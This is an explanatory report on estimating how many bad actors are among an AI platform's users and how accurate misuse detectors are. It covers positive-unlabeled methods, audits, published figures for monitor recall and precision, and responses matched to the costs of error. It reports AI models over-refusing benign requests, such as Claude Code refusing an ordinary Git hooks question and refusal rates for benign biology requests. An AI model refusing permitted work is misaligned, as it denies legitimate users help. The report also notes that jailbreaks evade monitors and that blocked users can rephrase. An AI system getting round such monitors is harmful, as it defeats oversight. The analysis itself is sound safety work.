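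On the hypothetical platform, the error would be large. In the training data, which contain 950 bad actors' accounts, *c* is 5.3%. Suppose accounts that look like the held-back cases have, on average, a 10% chance of being bad. The average score is then 0.53%, so the company would estimate about 9,500 bad actors instead of 950. In general, the estimated number of bad actors is too high by a factor of one divided by that average probability. The method did well in Elkan and Noto's own illustration, where 20 held-back cases gave an estimate of 0.193 for *c* and the true value was 0.2, but a third of the points there were positive.

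They also considered using the highest score on the platform as *c*, which requires only that one kind of account be certainly bad. They preferred the average because a single extreme score gives a much noisier estimate.

TIcE, a method by Bekker and Davis, estimates *c* from a group of accounts instead of a single one. Under SCAR, the expected share of confirmed cases in any group is at most *c*, because innocent accounts dilute it. TIcE grows a decision tree to find the group with the highest share and uses that share as *c*. In a comparison on 11 datasets, Bekker and Davis found TIcE and a kernel method called KM2 the most accurate, although KM2 was so slow that they could run it only on small subsets. With 100 confirmed cases, chance could easily mislead TIcE. In a search through thousands of small groups, it may find a group of 20 accounts that includes four confirmed cases by luck,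 which would suggest a *c* of 20% and only 500 bad actors.

Jain, White and colleagues' AlphaMax algorithm tries a series of candidate values for α and measures how well each fits the records. The fit should stay level up to α* and then worsen, so the algorithm picks the value where the curve bends most sharply. It first reduces each account to a single classifier score, which makes the calculation feasible when accounts have many features. The researchers proved that this step leaves α* unchanged if the classifier is ideal. Their example list of candidates starts at 0.01, which would mean 100,000 bad actors on the hypothetical platform. The company could use a finer list, but the bend would then have to be visible from 1,000 accounts in ten million.

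Best-bin estimation, by Garg and colleagues, turns the upper bound into an estimate:

1. Score the held-back confirmed cases and the unlabeled accounts with a classifier trained on other data.
2. At each threshold, divide the share of unlabeled accounts above it by the share of confirmed cases above it.
3. Add a margin for sampling error, which grows as recall falls.
4. Choose the threshold where the ratio plus the margin is lowest, and report the ratio there.

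The margin protects against the lucky thresholds described above, but with few confirmed cases it is so much larger than the ratios that it determines which threshold the algorithm chooses. If the company accepts a 5% risk of error and has 50 held-back cases, the margin is about 1.05 at the strict threshold and 0.26 at the loose one, while the ratios are 0.0001 and 0.0014. Given those two thresholds, the algorithm would choose the loose one and report 13,500 bad actors.

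All of these methods assume SCAR. Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, drop this assumption by sorting the confirmed cases into clusters of similar cases, each treated as a type of bad actor. They compare each cluster with all the unlabeled accounts to estimate what share of those accounts belong to that type, then add up the shares. This allows for investigators having caught different fractions of each type, such as a quarter of one and a sixtieth of another. For each type, the algorithm looks for the largest share that would not require more accounts at any given score than the unlabeled pool contains.

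This method still estimates a maximum, so it needs a region without innocent accounts for every type of offender. In the example with two patterns, if nothing else distinguished the accounts within a pattern, the method would count all of the unlabeled accounts with either pattern as bad, about 10,900, when only 900 are. Kumar and Lambert also assume that undiscovered offenders resemble some of the confirmed cases, and they warn that the estimate may otherwise be too low. For example, if investigators had found no careful offenders, the method would have no cluster for that type.

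### Error guarantees at one in 10,000

An error that would be small in most research on positive-unlabeled learning can be many times the true number of bad actors here. Kumar and Lambert note that researchers have tested few algorithms at shares of 5% or less, and the hypothetical company's share is 500 times lower. In one of their simulations, the true share was 10% and the estimate was 10.68%. On the hypothetical platform, an error of 0.68 percentage points would be 68,000 accounts. Their algorithm also searches in steps of 0.0001, or 1,000 accounts, which equals the total number of bad actors.

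Mathematical guarantees have the same limitation if they promise an absolute error instead of a percentage of the true value. For the ratio in best-bin estimation, Garg and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling error at every threshold is no more than

(1 / recall) × (√(ln(4/δ) / 2n_u) + ratio × √(ln(4/δ) / 2n_p))

Here n_u is the number of unlabeled accounts and n_p the number of held-back cases. With ten million accounts, 50 cases, 20% recall and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.00245, or 24,500 accounts. The estimate of 1,050 is therefore consistent with anything from almost no bad actors to more than 25,000. Nearly all of the limit comes from the term for unlabeled accounts, which doesn't shrink as offenders become rarer. Reducing that term to 100 accounts per ten million would take about 550 billion unlabeled accounts.

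The guarantee is far too pessimistic here. It has to hold for every threshold at once, and it treats the unlabeled accounts as a sample from a larger population, whereas the company can count the flags on its entire platform. The company's sampling error comes from the 50 held-back cases, so the range from 640 to 1,900 is more realistic. But that range accounts only for chance in which cases were held back. Innocent accounts above the threshold add a separate error, which Garg and colleagues show is at most (1 − α) × false positive rate / recall. The company can't measure this error without finding out how many of its flags are wrong.

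Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data Through the Lens of Kernel Embedding*, give an error bound that a company can calculate from its data. Their method also works if the unlabeled accounts come from a population with a different base rate from the one that supplied the confirmed cases. A company could therefore use confirmed cases and a sample of all accounts from an old product to estimate the share of bad actors on a new one. But the method assumes that only the base rate changes, so bad actors would have to behave the same way on both products, and so would innocent users. That may not hold, because a new product may attract a different kind of innocent user. Even if it did, the company would have to calculate whether the bound was tight enough to be useful for a share of one in 10,000.

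### Random audits

Bekker and Davis advise getting the base rate from another source where possible, such as earlier studies or a smaller dataset with complete labels. An AI company could create such a dataset by picking accounts at random and investigating each one. Estimating the rate this way requires no assumption about how investigators found the earlier cases or how innocent users behave.

Random audits require many reviews. If the company investigated 10,000 random accounts and found no bad actors, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 bad actors on the platform, because an audit would find none about 5% of the time at that rate. At the true rate of 1 in 10,000, an audit of this size would find none 37% of the time. To estimate the number to within about 20%, the company would need to find around 100 bad actors, which would take a million reviews.

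Auditing suspicious groups more heavily finds more bad actors per review but leaves the number on the rest of the platform uncertain. Suppose the company learned exactly how many bad actors had the conspicuous or careful pattern, then reviewed 10,000 random accounts with neither pattern and found no bad actors. Almost 3,000 bad actors could still be among the remaining 9,989,000 accounts.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when they examine random accounts. If they wrongly confirmed one innocent account in 10,000, a million reviews would produce about 100 false cases in addition to the 100 real ones, doubling the estimate. A language model could make a million reviews affordable, but it would need to wrongly confirm far fewer than one innocent account in 10,000.

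### Two detectors and outside referrals

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch have marks. The company could apply this method, known as capture-recapture, to two detectors that work in different ways. Suppose that after more investigation it has confirmed 300 bad actors found by detector A and 200 found by detector B, with 60 on both lists. Detector A found 60 of B's 200, or 30%. If it found the same share of all bad actors, there are 300 / 0.3, or 1,000:

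number of bad actors = (finds by A × finds by B) / finds by both

Chance alone would put the estimate anywhere from roughly 800 to 1,200. The larger danger is that the detectors are not independent and tend to miss the same people, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose A catches 280 of the 400 conspicuous bad actors and 20 of the 600 careful ones, while B catches 180 and 20. Even if their finds are independent within each group, about 127 people would be caught by both detectors instead of 60, and the estimate would be about 470 instead of 1,000.

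The estimate can also be too high. If the company bans the accounts A finds before B examines them, B can't find them, and the overlap shrinks. With 20 shared cases instead of 60, the estimate would be 3,000. The company can avoid this by running both detectors on the same stored records. It also has to confirm every case the detectors find, because false positives lengthen both lists and may add little to the overlap.

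A third detector would let the company compare how much each pair of detectors overlaps and notice that some agree too often. It would not reveal offenders that none of the three can detect.

Referrals from outside can serve as the second list. Suppose social media companies and security researchers report 40 people whom the hypothetical company confirms as bad actors, and its investigators had already found four of them. That suggests a label frequency of 10% and 1,000 bad actors in total, with a 95% interval for the total from about 430 to 2,500. These reports probably depend less on the company's filters than a second internal detector would. But outsiders are more likely to report a scam network that reaches thousands of victims than someone who asks for help with a weapon and never uses it, so the estimate would apply mainly to misuse that outsiders can see.

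### Published figures

AI companies publish many counts of misuse, but apparently no estimate of the share of their users who are bad actors. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and the figure for the first half of 2026 was 11.4 million. User growth, better detection and bans for lesser breaches could all contribute to such a rise, so it is weak evidence of how many serious offenders there are. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse are much closer to confirmed cases, but dividing that number by the company's total number of users would give at best the product of α and *c*.

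OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports made between January and June 2026 to the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual exploitation. A single user could account for several reports. Like the number of bans, the total depends on how much abuse OpenAI detects as well as how much there is.

OpenAI has also measured rates from samples of conversations, which avoids counting only what a company happened to catch. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether a public collection of old chats could predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in current use. They took about 100,000 conversations, had each of five models write a new final answer, and used another model to grade the answers in 19 categories, including help with violent wrongdoing and biological risk. They then compared the results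 with rates from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. A problem that occurs in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

These rates measure bad answers, not bad actors. A curious teenager can provoke a disallowed answer, and a careful criminal can spend months collecting answers that each look harmless. Conversations are also the wrong unit for counting people. If each account on the hypothetical platform had 200 conversations a year, a sample of 100,000 conversations would include about ten from bad actors, and a grader that reads one conversation at a time might not recognize any of them.

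Sheahan and Carroll's comparison also suggests caution about applying a rate measured in one setting to another. For three recent models, predictions from the public chats were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. The errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with AI agents, which use tools and carry out longer tasks, as in the other categories. Four in five of the banned cyber accounts had misused Claude Code, one such agent, so a rate measured in ordinary chats could poorly predict the number of attackers among its users.

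## Estimating precision and recall without confirmed negatives

The company can use its 50 held-back cases to estimate recall but not the false positive rate, which the earlier formula for precision requires. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives a version that instead uses the flag rate, which the company can measure. This version still requires α, the number the company knows least well.

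### Precision from a count of flags

The flag rate replaces the denominator of the earlier formula:

precision = (α × recall) / flag rate

Suppose the detector flags 40 of the 50 held-back cases and 10,799 accounts in total. Its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, and its flag rate is 0.108%. The same quantities also give the false positive rate:

false positive rate = (flag rate − α × recall) / (1 − α)

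| Bad actors on the platform | α | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.7% | 0.107% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7.4% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 0.028% |

The company would see the same 40 test cases and the same 10,799 flags in every row, so it couldn't tell from these counts which row is true. The uncertainty about recall matters much less, moving precision only between 6.2% and 8.2% in the middle row.

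An impossible result shows that one of the inputs is wrong. For example, an estimate of 20,000 bad actors on the platform would give a precision of 148%, so either that estimate or the recall must be too high.

Many evaluations avoid the need for α by counting every unlabeled account as innocent. At 80% recall, the company would then count only 80 of its 10,799 flags as correct, those on its 100 confirmed cases, for a precision of 0.74%. The true precision is ten times higher because the company has confirmed only a tenth of its bad actors. *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning* (Ramola, Jain and Radivojac, 2019) shows how large such errors can be with an example in which positives and negatives follow overlapping bell curves whose centers are two standard deviations apart. Half of the unlabeled examples are positive, and a quarter of those labeled positive are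 actually negative. A cut-off halfway between the centers classifies 84% of each group correctly, but taking the labels at face value would give an average accuracy of 59%.

The precision of new flags is lower than the precision of all flags, because some correct flags fall on offenders the company has already confirmed. On the hypothetical platform the difference is small. Leaving out the 80 flags on confirmed cases leaves 720 correct flags among 10,719, or 6.7%. If investigators had already caught 900 of the 1,000 bad actors, the detector would find only 80 new ones among 10,079 new flags, a precision of 0.8%. To calculate the precision of new flags, the company has to use the share of bad actors among unlabeled accounts as α and count only the flags on those accounts.

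### Why a high ranking score says little about precision

AUC, the measure of ranking used earlier, needs almost no correction when offenders are rare. The company can measure only the proxy AUC, which is too low because the unlabeled accounts include undiscovered bad actors who also score highly. Jain and colleagues show that the true value is

AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) / (1 − α)

If a fifth of the unlabeled accounts belonged to bad actors (α = 0.2), a perfect ranking would have a measured AUC of only 0.9. At an α of 0.0001, correcting for these accounts raises a measured AUC of 0.99 by about 0.00005. The company can therefore treat the 0.99 as correct if its test cases are representative of all bad actors.

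However, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 can have almost any precision. One such detector could rank every bad actor just below the highest-scoring 1% of innocent accounts, so its first 99,990 flags would all be wrong. Another could rank 980 bad actors at the very top and scatter the other 20 at random through the list, so its first 980 flags would all be correct.

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of innocent accounts left unflagged, has a similar weakness. The detector with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate scores 90%. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores higher, at 92.5%, although it would flag about 500,000 innocent accounts.

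The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the flags match the truth, is more useful. It is 0.24 for the detector with 80% recall and 0.04 for the one that flags half a million people. Ramola and colleagues proved that the coefficient computed from confirmed and unlabeled accounts equals the true one multiplied by a constant that doesn't depend on the detector. A company can therefore use it to compare detectors or choose a threshold without knowing α, although it still won't know the precision of the resulting flags. Ordinary accuracy and the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, don't have this property. In the bell-curve example, the threshold that maximizes the uncorrected version of either measure differs from the best threshold.

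### Wrong labels among the test cases

The recall estimate assumes that all 50 held-back cases are guilty. If β is the share that really are, and the others are typical innocent accounts, Jain and colleagues correct the measured recall as follows:

recall = ((1 − α) × measured recall − (1 − β) × flag rate) / (β − α)

Suppose 45 of the 50 are guilty and the detector flags 36 of them. It almost never flags a typical innocent account, so it flags none of the other five, and the measured recall is 36 out of 50, or 72%. With β at 90%, the formula gives the correct figure of 80%. Because α and the flag rate are small here, this is nearly the same as dividing 72% by 0.9.

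Wrong labels distort AUC far more than undiscovered offenders do. If β is 90%, a ranking with a true AUC of 0.99 has a measured AUC of about 0.94. An α of 0.0001 lowers the measured AUC by only about a thousandth as much.

The formula gives the wrong answer if the detector itself caused the mistakes. Suppose the five innocent accounts are on the list because an earlier version of the same detector flagged them and a reviewer wrongly agreed. The new version will probably flag them too. If it does, it flags 36 guilty accounts and five innocent ones, so the measured recall is 82%. The formula assumes that the detector would flag almost none of the five, so it raises the figure to 91%, further from the true 80%. A company that knows β but not the origin of the mistakes can only conclude that recall lies between 80% and 91%. The company would learn more by testing the detector on cases that neither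 the detector nor its earlier versions had found.

### Bounds from the ranks of known offenders

Claesen, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, turn the uncertainty about recall into upper and lower limits on the other measures. They assume SCAR, under which undiscovered offenders should be spread through the ranking in the same way as the known ones. Applied to the running example, their method works as follows:

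1. Rank all the accounts by score and note where the held-back cases fall.
2. Draw many new sets of 50 from those cases, allowing repeats, and measure recall in each set. The spread of the results gives an interval for recall at each cut-off.
3. Take the top of the interval and assume that this share of the undiscovered bad actors ranks above the cut-off. Count every other flag on an unlabeled account as wrong. This gives the lowest plausible false positive rate and the highest plausible precision.
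4. Repeat the calculation with the bottom of the interval to get the opposite limits.

The calculation uses only the number of undiscovered offenders, so it doesn't require guessing which accounts are theirs. The next table shows the resulting limits on precision for a detector that flags 10,799 accounts and catches 80% of its test cases. The recall interval comes from a standard formula instead of repeated draws.

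| Test cases flagged | Recall interval | Precision if there are 1,000 bad actors | Precision if there are 500 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 4.5% to 8.7% | 2.3% to 17% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | 6.2% to 8.2% | 3.1% to 16% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% | 7.1% to 7.7% | 3.5% to 15% |

More test cases narrow the limits considerably if the company knows how many bad actors there are, but even ten times as many cases hardly help if its estimate of that number could be wrong by a factor of two either way. Claesen and colleagues warn that precision-recall curves have limited use when only a rough estimate of the base rate is available.

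The method was tested on public data about forest cover, with 1,000 known positives and 39,000 unlabeled records, about half of them positive. The limits closely followed the true curves but were wider for precision than for the false positive rate, especially at low recall. A company that sets a strict threshold to avoid wrongful flags will have low recall, so it should expect wide limits on precision. Adding known negatives narrowed the limits only slightly, which suggests that the innocent accounts a company identifies through overturned bans would not narrow them much either.

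The limits don't account for bias in the known cases. In the earlier example with two patterns of misuse, a detector that flags all 8,000 conspicuous accounts appears to have 90% recall but actually has 40%. With 1,000 bad actors on the platform, the formula would give a precision of 11%, but only 5% of the flagged accounts would belong to bad actors.

### Reviewing a random sample of flags

The company can estimate precision without α or the recall estimate by investigating a random sample of the flagged accounts. If investigators confirm 15 bad actors in a sample of 200 from the 10,799, the estimated precision is 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 12%. A sample of 800 would roughly halve the width of the interval. Finding 15 bad actors by auditing a random sample of all accounts would take about 150,000 investigations.

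The sample of flags has to be random. Reviewers normally start with the highest-scoring accounts, where the share of flags they confirm can be many times the share among all flags. For example, 200 of the 210 accounts flagged at the detector's strict threshold belonged to bad actors. A company that had reviewed only those 210 could truthfully report that 95% of the flags it checked were correct, even though 93% of all its flags were wrong.

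Once the company has measured precision, it can run the formula backwards to estimate the number of bad actors:

α = (precision × flag rate) / recall

With 7.5% precision and 80% recall, this gives about 1,010 bad actors. Sampling error in the two inputs puts the number between roughly 610 and 1,680, and most of that range comes from the audit. A biased recall estimate could cause a larger error. For the detector that flags all 8,000 conspicuous accounts, an audit would find a precision of about 5%, or 400 bad actors. Dividing 400 by the apparent recall of 90% would give about 440 bad actors instead of 1,000.

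The company can estimate the number of bad actors among the flagged accounts much more reliably than the total, because the estimate doesn't depend on recall. The audit suggests about 810, with a range from 500 to 1,300. This sets a floor on the total, and the company could calculate a ceiling of 13,500 from the flag rate and recall.

#### Sampling by score

Reviewing a separate sample from each range of scores, or band, shows how quickly precision falls with the score. The strict, medium and loose thresholds used earlier divide the 10,799 flagged accounts into three bands. Suppose the company reviews 40 accounts from the top band and 80 from each of the other two.

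| Band | Flags | Reviewed | Confirmed | Estimated precision | Estimated bad actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 210 | 40 | 38 | 95% (84% to 99%) | 200 |
| Middle | 1,290 | 80 | 19 | 24% (16% to 34%) | 306 |
| Bottom | 9,299 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% (1.3% to 10%) | 349 |
| All flags | 10,799 | 200 | 60 | 7.9% | 855 |

The company can't calculate overall precision as 60 divided by 200, or 30%, because it deliberately reviewed a disproportionate number of accounts from the top. It has to estimate the number of bad actors in each band and add the results.

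A simple random sample of 200 would include only about four accounts from the top band, too few to show whether its precision was 50% or 95%. The company needs to know this to treat the bands differently. Dividing the reviews this way barely improves the overall estimate, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the bottom band, where three confirmations are consistent with anything from about 120 to 970 bad actors. Using about 150 of the 200 reviews there would reduce the uncertainty in the overall estimate as much as a simple random sample of about 320 would, but would leave only a few reviews for the top band.

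#### Reviewers' mistakes

An audit measures what reviewers confirm, and at low precision their mistakes can make up much of the result. Suppose they confirm 95% of guilty accounts and wrongly confirm 2% of innocent ones, as in the earlier two-stage example. The share they confirm can be corrected in much the same way as recall on a list with wrong labels:

precision = (share confirmed − false confirmation rate) / (share of guilty confirmed − false confirmation rate)

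If reviewers confirmed 7.5% of the sample, the true precision is about 5.9%, and the estimated number of bad actors drops from about 1,010 to 800. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of innocent accounts and still confirm 95% of guilty ones, the true precision is only 2.8%. Missing offenders matters much less, because a sample of 200 contains only about 15 offenders.

The company can reduce this error with little extra work by having a second team reinvestigate the 15 confirmed accounts without seeing the first team's reasoning. In the top band, where nearly every account is guilty, the larger risk is that reviewers clear a careful offender, so some of the accounts cleared there are worth reinvestigating too.

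### Why recall remains the weaker figure

Reviewing flagged accounts cannot show how many bad actors the detector missed. Random audits of unflagged accounts would help little. If investigators checked 10,000 of them and found no bad actors, the detector could still have missed almost 3,000, so recall could be anywhere from 21% to 100%.

Investigators could concentrate on accounts just below the threshold, where they would find more offenders per review. This would show whether lowering the threshold was worthwhile, but it would miss people whose behavior the detector scores as ordinary.

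Outside referrals can provide a check on recall. Suppose the detector had already flagged 24 of the 40 bad actors in the earlier referral example. Estimated recall would then be 60%, with an interval of about 45% to 74%. Using 60% instead of 80% would raise the estimated number of bad actors from about 1,010 to 1,350, but audited precision would stay at 7.5%. A company that can report only one figure with confidence should therefore report audited precision.

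### Published accuracy of OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI has published recall and precision for two monitors that look for dangerous biology content. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on an agent that browses the web and uses a computer, describes how the monitors run in sequence on all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the system can show it to the user.

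| Monitor | What counts as positive | Recall | Precision | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Anything related to biology | 96.0% | 73.7% | Examples representing live traffic, with synthetic labels |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons content, or substantial help with research that could be misused | 83.8% | 64.7% | Difficult cases that biology experts labeled |

OpenAI repeated these figures in its GPT-5 report because it reused the monitors without new testing. The company put recall first and accepted that the monitors would sometimes block safe uses.

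Both precision figures measure the share of flags that are correct, not the share of flagged users who are bad actors. For example, the topical classifier is correct when it flags a student who asks how cells divide. OpenAI designed the test set to resemble live traffic, so the classifier's precision may hold there, in which case about a quarter of what it passes on has nothing to do with biology. A correct flag from the reasoning monitor may not point to a bad actor either, because the high-risk category includes work that could help develop vaccines.

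The reasoning monitor's 64.7% also depends on how many of the test examples were harmful, which OpenAI does not state. The next table shows the false positive rate the published figures would imply for three possible test sets, and what precision would be if harmful content were rarer in live biology conversations than in the test set.

| Harmful share of test set | Implied false positive rate | Precision if 1% of live biology conversations are harmful | Precision if 0.01% are |
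|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 11% | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 14% | 0.16% |

These precisions are probably too low, because OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by including borderline cases and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Most biology questions are much easier to clear, so the monitor should make fewer mistakes on them. Recall on ordinary attempts at misuse might also be higher than 83.8%. But the published 64.7% doesn't show what share of the monitor's live flags is correct.

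OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer test set for the misuse monitors. Experts in biology and cybersecurity were among those who checked the examples. The set combines borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from live traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior that OpenAI had not seen in use. It is useful for testing whether a monitor recognizes known dangers, but it can't be used to measure precision on live traffic, because its share of harmful examples depends on how many OpenAI included.

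An outside test in the same document gives figures that carry over better to other base rates. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, sent harmful and benign requests to GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the harmful requests (its recall) and 4.7% of the benign ones (its false positive rate). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and 1%, respectively.

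GPT-6 Astra stops more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a smaller share of its refusals would be correct if harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, about one refusal in 150 would be correct for GPT-5.6 Sol and one in 570 for GPT-6 Astra. Both figures assume that SecureBio's benign requests resemble ordinary ones. A test of biological safeguards probably contains more sensitive topics than normal traffic does, so the true false positive rates may be lower. The figures also count refusals, which harm an innocent user far less than a ban does.

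SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that such results also depend on which safeguards are on. In a test about evading biological screening, every version with the full production safeguards refused the requests. An early version without the separate classifiers rarely refused them, but an updated version that OpenAI supplied later refused them all. A test containing only requests that a model should refuse measures only recall, so a detector that blocked everyone would also get a perfect score.

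All of these figures describe content or requests, not accounts. OpenAI came closer to testing detection of users when it sent two days of traffic from red teamers, people it had asked to attack the system, through its enforcement process. The process queued every active red teamer for high-risk human review, and staff banned the accounts. This is evidence of high recall for people who persistently try to extract dangerous biological information, but red teamers don't have to hide their purpose over months as a careful offender would. OpenAI also did not say how many red teamers were active on those days. If there were 16, the size of one of its expert teams, a process with 90% recall would still catch all of them about 19% of the time.

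## Choosing a response to fit the probability and the harm

A company that has measured its precision still has to decide what to do about each flagged account. It could ask the user for identification, ban the account or call the police. A mistaken ban or police report hurts an innocent person far more than a mistaken request for identification, so it needs stronger evidence.

### The cost rule

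Suppose *p* is the probability that an account belongs to a bad actor. *B* is the cost of acting against an innocent user, and *A* is the cost of leaving an offender alone. If the company acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × B, because it does damage only when the user is innocent. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × A. Acting is cheaper when p × A is larger than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

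p > B / (A + B)

Say the hypothetical company values the harm from a bad actor it leaves alone at 50. An identity check takes an innocent user a few minutes, a harm the company values at 1. A permanent ban can take away an innocent user's saved work and a tool their job depends on, a harm it values at 100. The rule then supports a check when the probability that a user is a bad actor is above 1/51, or 2%, and a ban when it is above 100/150, or 67%. These thresholds depend only on the ratio between the harm to an innocent user and the harm from a bad actor. The company therefore accepts checking up to 50 innocent people for each offender but banning at most one innocent person for every two offenders.

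At 7.4% precision, the average flag justifies a check but not a ban. The expected harm is 3.7 from doing nothing about such an account, 0.9 from a check and 92.6 from a ban. Across all 10,799 flagged accounts, checks would do 9,999 units of harm to innocent users and prevent up to 40,000. Bans would prevent no more than that and do about a million units of harm to innocent users.

This arithmetic assumes that the action stops the offender. If it often fails, A should include only the harm it prevents. Suppose an identity check stops only one offender in ten because the others have usable documents. A is then 5 and the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, so the average flag no longer justifies even the check.

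The company should also compare a severe response with the next milder one, not just with doing nothing. If a check stops half of all offenders, a ban prevents 25 more units of harm than the check but does 99 more to an innocent user. The probability needed to justify a ban therefore rises from 67% to 99/124, or about 80%.

### A probability for each account

Few accounts have a 7.4% chance of belonging to a bad actor. The audit described earlier sampled flagged accounts from three score bands, and the probability differed greatly between bands.

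| Band | Flags | Estimated chance that an account is bad | Response the rule supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 210 | 95% (84% to 99%) | Ban |
| Middle | 1,290 | 24% (16% to 34%) | Identity check |
| Bottom | 9,299 | 3.8% (1.3% to 10%) | Identity check, unless the true figure is below 2% |

If the company treated every flag as average, it would ban nobody, and about 200 bad actors in the top band would face only an identity check.

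To apply the rule to single accounts, the company needs calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the accounts it gives a 20% chance of being bad really are bad. The raw scores of a positive-unlabeled model usually aren't calibrated, because training can push them too low or, with extra weight on the bad class, too high. The corrections rely on SCAR or on an estimate of α. A more direct method is to audit a sample from each score band and use the share of bad actors found, corrected for reviewers' mistakes, as the probability for every account in the band. This is imprecise when samples are small. If reviewers found 27 bad actors among 40 accounts, the estimate would be 67.5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 52% to 80%, which is too wide to settle whether a ban is justified.

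A band can also be calibrated overall but wrong for groups within it. If security testers held half the accounts in the middle band and 5% of those testers were bad actors, the other half would need a rate of 43% for the band to average 24%. A response suited to a 24% probability would be too harsh for the testers.

### When reviewers run out of time

The rule assumes the company can carry out every action the rule supports. If an employee has to review each case and there is time for only 2,000, the company can cover the top two bands and 500 accounts from the bottom one. The other 8,799 accounts pass the 2% threshold but are not reviewed.

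Ordering the queue by expected harm relative to investigation time works better than ordering it by probability alone. An account with a 40% chance of sending spam, which has a harm score of 50, has an expected harm of 20. An account with a 5% chance of helping with a mass poisoning, which has a harm score of 5,000, has an expected harm of 250. The second account should go first unless it would take more than 12.5 times as long to investigate.

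Slow reviews also raise the cost of mild actions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, describes how security professionals can apply for fewer blocks on their work. Anthropic aims to answer the simplest applications in two days and those for offensive testing in two weeks, but says that offensive testing applications currently take longer because of high demand. If a similar delay raised the cost of the hypothetical company's check from 1 to 5, the threshold would rise to 5/55, or 9.1%, and the average flag would no longer justify the check.

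### Watching, blocking and limiting

Watching an account is the mildest response, since an innocent user may never notice it, but it can still intrude on privacy because someone may read the user's private conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers who assess a flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time, under confidentiality rules and with limited access to user information. Watching makes sense when more evidence could change the decision and the likely harm is slow enough to allow time to gather it.

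A company can also delay an answer. For customers who build on its models, OpenAI may hold back a suspicious user's response while it runs more checks, instead of showing it word by word as usual. If the checks find nothing wrong, the answer appears, and an innocent user has lost a little time.

The next step is to block a single request. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone may use Claude to review code or patch known flaws, but its classifiers may interrupt work such as analyzing malware or testing whether an exploit works. Each block does little harm, and a company that blocks only the request doesn't have to judge the person. But blocks affect many innocent people. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes Claude Code refusing a request to look for interesting patterns in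 the settings for Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. A block also shows an offender roughly where the limit is, and the offender can then rephrase. Companies can reduce this problem by counting the blocks. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blocked answer on biology also triggers an automated review of the activity, with a human review when needed.

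In October 2026, OpenAI announced a similar sequence for violence. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The pause then depends on several chats instead of one, but a novelist working on a murder story could set off the same signal every time.

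A company can also limit what an account can do without closing it. OpenAI uses people's behavior to estimate which users are under 18 and moves them to a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults moved by mistake can prove their age through Persona, a company that checks identity documents. Because a mistaken restriction does little harm and can be fixed quickly, OpenAI can accept many errors, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give the number of users it misplaces.

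In cybersecurity, OpenAI instead limits access by default. Ordinary accounts get standard access, and security researchers have to apply for the most capable tools through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, now called Daybreak Access, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a physical form of login that is hard to steal remotely. Those who don't can keep using ChatGPT but lose the extra access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains. This arrangement doesn't require OpenAI to estimate anyone's guilt, but it denies the most capable tools to legitimate defenders who haven't applied or can't qualify.

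### Proof of identity or profession

The current version of Anthropic's program has three tiers, and the evidence it asks for rises with the danger of the work.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users |
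| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government |

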